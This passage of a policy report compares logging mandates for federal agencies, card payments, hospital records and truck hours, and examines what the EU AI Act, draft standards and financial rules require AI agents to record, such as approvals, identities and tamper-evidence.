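Other ratings also suggest that agencies could respond to attacks better than their logging levels implied. In 2022, inspectors general rated all 23 agencies at level 3 or higher out of 5 for incident response, and 15 of them at level 4 or 5. But those ratings covered plans and processes, and an agency with a good plan may still lack the logs it needs.

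GAO recommended that 19 agencies meet the logging requirements in full, and CISA expected Microsoft's free logs to help. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a page that tracks the recommendations, still listed all 19 as open in May 2026. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has enough evidence to close it, so some agencies may have complied by then.

### What replaced M-21-31

The White House withdrew M-21-31, its logging rule for federal agencies, on May 22, 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) wrote that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies." He credited the old rule with improving agencies' basic abilities but gave no figures.

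The new rule, M-26-14, begins with the purpose of the logs, which is to spot attacks as they happen and reconstruct them afterward. Logs must let an agency determine which identity performed an operation and which data someone viewed, changed or destroyed. An "identity" can be just an account, so an agency could meet the identity requirement even if an AI agent and its user shared a login.

Agencies now report what percentage of their systems has reached each level, so one bad system no longer gives the whole agency a rating of zero. They also have to keep logs for a minimum of one year, down from 30 months, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*.

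The new rule, M-26-14, makes protection against tampering less urgent. M-21-31 required agencies to check logs against stored fingerprints at the Basic level, but M-26-14 doesn't mention fingerprints until level 3. The new rule also seems to contradict itself on retention. Its baseline requires logs to be searchable for at least six months, but a system can reach level 3, the highest level with a deadline, with logs that are searchable for only three months.

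According to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), the new rule's deadlines run from August 20, 2026, when CISA published the technical guidance. Agencies' plans were therefore due on November 18. Systems have to reach level 1 by December 18 and level 3 by July 6, 2027, so there are no results yet.

CISA's guidance warns that agencies can collect logs and still be unable to use them. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* explains that a log can be useless in an investigation if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or contains only summaries. CISA also gives agencies a checklist for testing whether their logs work in practice.

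### Card companies also required someone to read the logs

Businesses that handle payment cards have had a common logging rule since December 2004, when the major card companies published a joint security standard, now called PCI DSS. Under Requirement 10, they must log access to card data, administrators' actions, failed logins and attempts to stop logging. Each entry must identify the user, the action, the time, the result, where the action came from and what it affected. Businesses must protect the log from changes and keep it for a year, with the latest three months ready to search.

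Unlike M-21-31, Requirement 10 always requires logs to identify the user. It also requires businesses to review the most important logs daily, and since March 2025 they have had to automate that review.

Card companies enforce the standard mainly through contracts with banks, which in turn bind merchants to it. A merchant that fails to comply can face fines or higher fees, and could lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants generally need a formal assessment every year, while many small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. The first deadline for merchants was in June 2005.

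More than a decade later, many businesses still didn't comply all year round. The phone company Verizon, which also carries out assessments, checked organizations between their annual reviews. Its *Payment Security Report* series found that 55% met the whole standard in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. Evidently, organizations often let their controls lapse after passing a review. These figures come only from Verizon's clients and cover all twelve requirements, so a business could have failed for reasons unrelated to logs.

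In Verizon's *2009 Data Breach Investigations Report*, investigators judged that 66% of victims had enough evidence in their logs to discover the breach if they had analyzed the logs more carefully. In the 2010 edition, 86% of victims had evidence in their logs, but outsiders discovered 61% of the breaches. Not all of the victims handled payment cards.

These percentages probably exaggerate how rarely companies read their logs. A company that read them and stopped an intruder early would have had no major breach for Verizon to investigate. The investigators also knew an attack had happened, which made the relevant entries much easier to recognize among millions of others.

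Even when staff read a warning, they may not act on it. The retailer Target passed its card security assessment in September 2013. That November, its security software raised alerts about the attackers who went on to steal about 40 million card numbers. Target's staff looked at the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up.

### Hospitals had the logs, but many could delete them

US hospitals got audit logs as part of the electronic health record software they bought. From 2011, the government paid hospitals and doctors to use this software if it was federally certified, and certification required an audit log. These payments reached $13.5 billion by March 2013. From 2015, hospitals and doctors that didn't use certified software properly faced cuts in their Medicare payments.

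The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sent a questionnaire to 864 hospitals that had received the money, and 95% responded. Its report, *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013), compares their answers with the fraud safeguards that industry experts had recommended.

| What hospitals reported | Share |
|---|---|
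| Their audit log always stays on | 96% |
| It records the date, time and user | 100% |
| It records the original author when someone enters data on another person's behalf | 67% |
| It records when a user disables the log | 61% |
| They can delete the log | 44% |
| They can disable it | 33% |
| They can edit it | 11% |

Almost every hospital therefore had a log, but many could tamper with it. These hospitals said only certain people, such as system administrators, could do so. However, a software maker told the inspector general that any programmer could delete its log. At a third of the hospitals, when an assistant typed in a note for someone else, the log also didn't reliably show who had written it. An agent's log may similarly omit the person who set the task.

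The hospitals reported all this themselves, and nobody checked their answers. All four software makers interviewed said that customers couldn't disable the logs in their products, which seems to conflict with what 33% of the hospitals reported. Those hospitals may have used other products or misunderstood their own.

The rules have also changed since the questionnaire went out. From October 2013, hospitals in the program needed software that met newer criteria, which prohibited altering or deleting the log but still let authorized users switch it off. The inspector general recommended closing that gap, and the office in charge of certification agreed to propose a change.

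### What hospitals used their logs for

In the same questionnaire, 95% of hospitals said they analyzed their audit logs, 46% of them monthly. The inspector general's staff visited eight hospitals and found that all eight used the logs to look for privacy breaches, such as an employee opening the file of a celebrity or relative. None looked for false or inflated bills, which was the purpose of the recommendations. Hospitals blamed staff shortages, missing user guides, poor training and difficulty interpreting the data.

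Hospitals have a clear reason to look for employees who snoop in patient records, because privacy law can punish the hospital for it. They have less reason to look for inflated bills, which bring them money. Medicare's contractors had more reason to look for those, but they had received little guidance on reviewing audit logs, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Safeguards in Electronic Health Records*.

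Even privacy reviews sometimes failed. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid the government $5.5 million to settle a privacy case. Someone had used a former employee's login to open patient records daily for a year, affecting 80,000 people. Memorial could have found the problem within days from its system activity logs, but it hadn't reviewed them regularly, despite years of warnings in its own risk assessments.

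Researchers later used the logs to study clinical work as well. Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2020) reviewed 85 such studies in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, including some that measured how long doctors spend on computer work. A record kept for accountability can therefore also be used to measure productivity, which is one reason employees may distrust it.

### Truck drivers got a log they couldn't easily falsify

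Federal rules generally let a truck driver drive for up to 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. Drivers used to write their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. A 2012 law led to a mandate for electronic logging devices, which record engine activity and let an officer check whether the driver has kept within the limits. *Transportation Safety Regulations via the Electronic Logging Device Mandate*, published in Choices, explains that the mandate made the limits easier to enforce but didn't change them. A violation can bring a fine and count against the driver's license.

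Most trucks needed an electronic logging device by December 18, 2017, except those with pre-2000 engines. Strict enforcement began on April 1, 2018. That year the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, said officers had cited fewer than 1% of the drivers they inspected for lacking a required device.

Small trucking companies had fought the mandate for electronic logging devices. DiGiacomo (2017) told Congress on behalf of an association of small carriers that the devices wouldn't significantly improve safety. Drivers also felt that the government didn't trust them. The researcher Karen Levy said in Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* that many drivers thought the real problems were low pay and long waits at loading docks.

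Some companies used the new equipment to watch drivers more closely. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the mandate became the basis for corporate surveillance, because the devices companies had to buy could do much more than record hours.

### Did the devices make roads safer?

The government had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested whether it did. Their data covered four million roadside inspections, and all crashes serious enough to be recorded federally, from January 2017 to September 2018.

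Comparing crashes before and after the mandate would not have been enough, because freight traffic and weather also change from year to year. But many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a control group. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the mandate as

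(small carriers after − small carriers before) − (large carriers after − large carriers before)

The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the mandate.

In MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers describe an earlier version of the analysis and give the underlying figures.

| Measure | Independent owner-operators | Large carriers |
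|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | 10.6% before the mandate, 8.0% under light enforcement, 6.0% under strict enforcement | Very few, with almost no change |
| Unsafe driving violations per week, 2017 to 2018 | Up 43% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week, 2017 to 2018 | Up 11.6% | Slightly down, but not statistically significant |

Drivers clearly obeyed the hours limits more often. Violations fell when the devices arrived and again when penalties became stricter, which suggests that both the record and the enforcement mattered. The violation rate leveled off at about 5–6% for owner-operators. The researchers suspect that some drivers still broke the limits because officers rarely inspected them.

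But drivers also committed more unsafe driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. In the table, these violations rose about 37 percentage points more among owner-operators than among large carriers. The published study's estimate for companies with a single truck is lower. Their unsafe driving violations rose 26% while their hours violations fell 43%, according to University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

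Pay is the likely reason. Suppose a driver paid by the mile used to drive 12 hours at 60 miles per hour and write down 11. To cover the same 720 miles in a true 11 hours, the driver has to average more than 65. Scott and colleagues call this offense displacement, a criminology term for responding to a crackdown on one offense by committing another. It resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure.

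The results for crashes are less certain. Crashes among small carriers didn't fall and may have risen, but the data end less than nine months after the mandate began. Small carriers may also have gained more business than large ones in 2018. The researchers adjusted for overall shipping volumes and the number of registered carriers, but this only partly addresses that possibility. They also shared their data and asked others to repeat the work.

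The study could support different policies. The researchers suggested more flexible limits on working hours. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* reports that a foundation linked to owner-operators agreed that the devices hadn't improved safety, but worried that safety advocates would use the study to argue for speed limiters.

Something similar could happen with AI agents. If a company checks only that each email has a recorded approval, Chen may start approving emails without reading them. The records would be complete, but the emails could be worse.

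### How the four mandates compare

| | Federal agencies | Payment cards | Hospitals | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they had to record | Activity on computers and networks | Access to card data and related systems | Access and changes to patient records | Drivers' working hours |
| Deadline | In stages from August 2022 to August 2023 | From June 2005 | Before claiming payments, which began in 2011 | December 2017 |
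| Enforcement | Reports to the White House and audits, but no fines | Contracts, with possible fines | Payments for using certified software, and later cuts | Roadside inspections and fines |
| Measured compliance | 3 of 23 agencies at the required level on time | 28–55% met the full standard between reviews, 2016–2020 | 96% said the log was always on | Under 1% of inspected drivers cited for lacking a device |
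| Protection from changes | Part of the lowest level, which 17 agencies missed | Part of the standard | 44% could delete the log | Harder to falsify than paper |
| Whether anyone read it | State caught intruders, but there is no overall figure | Many victims missed evidence in their logs | 95% said they did, mostly to protect privacy | Officers did, at the roadside |
| Change in behavior | No good measure | No good measure | No good measure | Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving |

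The compliance figures aren't directly comparable because the federal figure counts agencies that met every requirement, while the hospital figure relies on hospitals' own reports that a log was running. If GAO had asked agencies only whether they kept logs, all 23 would probably have said yes.

### Which features went with success?

Hospitals and truckers bought products that already kept logs, so hospitals didn't have to design an audit log and truck drivers didn't have to decide which engine data to store. Federal agencies, by contrast, had to collect data from thousands of different systems, many of them old. This is a reason to regulate what AI agent products record by default, since a rule for deployers would leave each company to work out its own settings. But hospitals could still switch off or delete the logs that came with their software, so default logs also need protection against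 this.

Logs also had more effect when someone used them to answer a specific question and had a reason to care about the answer. A roadside officer wants to know whether a driver exceeded the limit. A hospital's privacy staff want to know who opened a celebrity's file. The State Department's alert checked whether an unfamiliar program had opened a mailbox. Daily reviews under the card rules were much more open-ended, and an employee could complete one without noticing an attack.

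The truck mandate covered the least and had the clearest effect on behavior. The White House gave up on M-21-31, the broadest mandate, partly because of the amount of data. But a narrow rule can miss important behavior, such as speeding, which the truck log did not record. For the email agent, a rule that covered only approvals would be cheap and easy to check, but it would miss an approved email that disclosed an account number.

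Penalties seem to matter, but they don't guarantee compliance. Violations of drivers' hours limits fell further when enforcement became stricter. Merchants also faced penalties, yet many let their security lapse between reviews. This may be because an officer can check a driver on any day, while a merchant knows roughly when the assessor will come.

### Why four cases can't settle it

These four mandates are too few to determine which feature caused the success, because there are at least as many possible causes. Hospitals and truckers both got their logs in a product, but hospitals also received large payments, and truckers faced roadside fines. Any of these could explain why so many complied. The same problem came up with insurers and multi-factor authentication.

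The cases aren't a random sample. They are well documented because an auditor, a security company or a team of researchers decided to study them, often after something had gone wrong. A logging rule that worked without problems might never have been studied.

Only the truck study has a control group, and even there the large carriers chose to install the devices early, so they may have differed from small ones in other ways. A regulator could get stronger evidence by phasing in a logging rule across similar organizations in random order. It could then give each group the same test complaints and count how many each group could resolve from its records.

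## What do current AI rules require agents to record?

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require AI agents to log their work automatically, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Those uses include screening job applicants but usually not issuing refunds or writing code. Even a hiring agent's log won't have to name the person who approved a decision, although some older financial rules already require such a name.

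### The logging duties in the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organization that uses it to keep logs.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can record events automatically | The system's whole life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
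| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations where the system may become dangerous or change substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the provider must work out which events qualify.

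Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 does not require any other kind of system to record who verified a result.

The six-month period for keeping logs is a minimum. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* shows that the period must also suit the system's purpose and that data protection law may change it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that their sector's laws require.

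According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep logs for at least six months. The legal text requires this only "to the extent such logs are under their control", a condition the summary omits. If an agent uses a tool on another company's server and only that company has a log of what the tool did, neither the agent's provider nor its deployer would have to keep that log.

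### When the duties start and what a breach costs

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements as reasons for amending the Act, but they did not change the text of Article 12.

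A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor that launched a hiring agent in November 2027 could sell it without the required logs for some time. Vendors update agents often, so the exemption may be short, but it isn't clear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

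A provider or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this to slightly larger companies called small mid-caps. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million if it qualifies for the lower limit and up to €15 million if it doesn't.

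The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep the data it needs to check compliance. Like the US court order to preserve ChatGPT's logs, such an order helps only if the company records that data.

### Does the law cover these three agents?

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base this purpose on how the provider describes the system in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. If the purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III, the system isn't high-risk under that part of the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

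| Agent | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Screens job applicants | Yes, because Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates | The agent does only a narrow preparatory task and doesn't profile people |
| Issues refunds to shoppers | Normally no | A public authority uses it to decide who must repay welfare benefits |
| Writes code | Normally no | The employer also uses it to evaluate its developers |

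An employer can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter make the final choice, because a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). A vendor can't avoid them by splitting the work among several agents either, because the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing the agents together, according to the law firm Freshfields.

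Annex III also covers systems that assess whether someone deserves credit. The law firm ADVANT Nctm reports that the guidelines exclude systems used only for customer service from that category, which would probably exclude a bank's refund agent.

General office agents are harder to classify. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service wouldn't exclude that use if the sales material promoted it.

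If the provider clearly excludes hiring and a customer still uses the agent to rank applicants, the customer may take on the provider's duties, including responsibility for logging in a product it didn't build.

These guidelines aren't binding, though Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, calls them a strong indication of how the Commission will interpret the Act. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy.

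### What a hiring agent's log could still leave out

Suppose an agent ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter named Haas rejects the lowest 300. The employer requires recruiters to read every application before rejecting it. Eight months later, a rejected applicant complains of discrimination. The table compares the Act's requirements with the five conditions Nian and colleagues set for an audit record.

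| Condition | What the Act requires | What the log could lack |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | The applicant's score and the information behind it |
| Lifecycle coverage | The ability to log throughout the system's life | An earlier ranking that Haas discarded |
| Policy checkability | Nothing specific to the employer's own rules | Whether Haas opened the application |
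| Responsibility attribution | A competent person to oversee the system | Haas's name |
| Evidence integrity | No tamper-evident log | Any sign that someone had edited an entry |

The Act partly meets the conditions on actions and lifecycle coverage, though "life" here means the years a product is in use, not the stages of a single run. It doesn't meet the other three conditions. The general cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems may keep outsiders away from the log, but they don't require a way to detect changes made by the employer's own administrator.

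The employer might also have deleted the log after six months. It could struggle to defend that period as suitable for a hiring system if applicants had longer to bring a claim.

Article 12 can be read more strictly because it requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough to comply when people and AI work together. The paper attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. On this reading, a log that omitted Haas would break the law. The duties haven't started yet, so no court has had to decide whether this reading is right.

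### The logging standard isn't finished

Technical standards could clarify some of what agents need to record. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI logging, and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU formally cites a European standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. Providers may also comply in other ways.

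CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, possible attacks, users' requests and the results, and human oversight. The draft requires logs to contain some information but only recommends other information, so a provider could follow the standard and still omit anything that is only recommended.

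An employer that requires a recruiter to read each application knows beforehand that someone may ask whether the recruiter did. The draft's introduction says that people "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running," which is a fair point about unexpected faults but doesn't apply to approvals.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European companion to ISO/IEC 24970, has sections on how to identify the events to log, reassess that choice over time and protect the log. It builds on the ISO/IEC standard, so providers will need both.

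Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that its companion had gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, still lists the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*, with publication planned for June 14, 2027. That would leave providers less than six months before the duties start for hiring agents. The quality management standard is further ahead; European standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

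### Financial rules already ask for names

Some existing rules apply to agents because they cover an activity, regardless of who or what carries it out. The table includes only the ones that concern records of actions.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU securities reporting rules | Law | Which person or algorithm within an investment firm made a trading decision, kept for five years | Who put the algorithm to work |
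| US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 | Law | Brokers' business communications, kept for three years and protected from untraceable changes | The steps an agent took before it sent a message |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Binding on US brokers | Who approved a mass communication to retail investors, and when | Messages to only a few people |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Supervisory expectation | Brokers should consider how to track agents' actions and decisions | Any new legal duty |
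| California's rules on automated hiring decisions | Law | Data from the system, kept for four years | Data that the employer never created or received |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Law | Network logs, kept for at least six months | Who approved an action |
| China's 2026 guide on AI agents | Guidance | A central register of agents and their developers | What each agent did |

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, comes closest to requiring the record needed for rule E-4 on email approvals. If the company in the email example were a broker and its agent sent the same message to 26 retail investors within 30 days, a qualified supervisor would generally have to approve the message first. The firm would also have to record the supervisor's name and the date. FINRA wrote this rule for communications prepared by people, but it also applies when an agent writes the text.

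Under the EU's trading rules, a firm can report an algorithm's identifier in place of a person's name when the algorithm makes a trading decision. A supervisor can then see which program acted, but needs a separate record to find out who was in charge of it.

The rejected applicant would be better off in California in one respect, because employers there have been required since October 2025 to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Any records would still be available in the eighth month. But an applicant would benefit from having both rules, since California's preserves whatever records exist, while Article 12 requires the product to be capable of making them.

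China's other documents on agent logs are also guidance. Its national cybersecurity emergency team recommends that users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, set up a complete log-audit system. A national standards committee advises operators of large AI models to log both system and user activity.

### What the voluntary guidance adds

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organizations to decide which actions need a person's approval and to give agents identities, so that they can track each agent and establish who is responsible for it. A company that followed this advice would stop running five agents through one shared account.

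The US standards institute NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026. Its cybersecurity center also published a paper requesting ideas on agents' identity and authorization, including how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how organizations could tie each action to a human's permission. These are the right questions for an audit record, but the paper doesn't specify what companies should log.

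The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more specific about who should handle logging. Agent developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and should let users inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should configure those logs for their own use, protect them from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them (the orchestration layer) should keep the records consistent across agents and companies.

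In the email example, the developer would have to make it possible to record an approval, and the company would have to connect its approval program and protect the resulting record. This division of duties is harder to apply if the agent hands the email to another company's agent and each company runs its own coordinating software, because either company could argue that the other was responsible for linking the records.

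Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, and it does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. The Consensus also describes regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions, which overstates what the Act requires.

### Have the rules changed any products?

No vendor seems to have publicly cited a legal duty as its reason for adding records of agent actions. Several companies have built features that fit the guidance. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, for example, and Alibaba Cloud logs changes to agents' credentials. But these features also help with security, and customers may have asked for them, so they aren't evidence that regulation had an effect.

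The law's influence is easier to see in documents than in products. The EU's template purchasing clauses repeat Article 12's wording on automatic logs, and vendors use the Act in their marketing. In *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, Glacis told employers to treat August 2, 2026, as the deadline until lawmakers formally adopted the delay. Companies that prepared for that date may have improved their logs early, but the postponement gave others a reason to wait.

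The US health-privacy settings in Anthropic's Cowork limit how far back administrators can retrieve sessions. A privacy law therefore seems to have affected Cowork's records more visibly than any logging law, by making them less available.

### Would the logs be unused paperwork?

Critics of logging mandates can point to hospitals that never checked their logs for false bills and to companies that missed evidence of a breach in theirs. Under the AI Act, a company could likewise store six months of logs and never open them. The privacy association IAPP warns of a similar problem with human oversight. It says teams often point to an organizational chart as proof, when real evidence would be a named reviewer, the power to intervene and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

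In the Act's 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, and they softened a duty to train staff in AI. The ISO/IEC 24970 committee also acknowledges that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down.

They reply that the logs have a purpose. The Act's preamble presents records as essential for tracing how a system performs, checking that it complies and monitoring it after sale. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. An employer that never looked at its logs would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

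This only partly answers the objection. Monitoring for danger is as open-ended as the daily log reviews in the payment card rules, so an employer could do it without checking whether Haas read an application. A complaint is more likely to prompt that check. Under the amended Act, a body that enforces discrimination law can request relevant records through the market regulator, which can obtain them from the provider or the employer. The hiring agent's log would then be used, provided it named Haas and the employer still had it.
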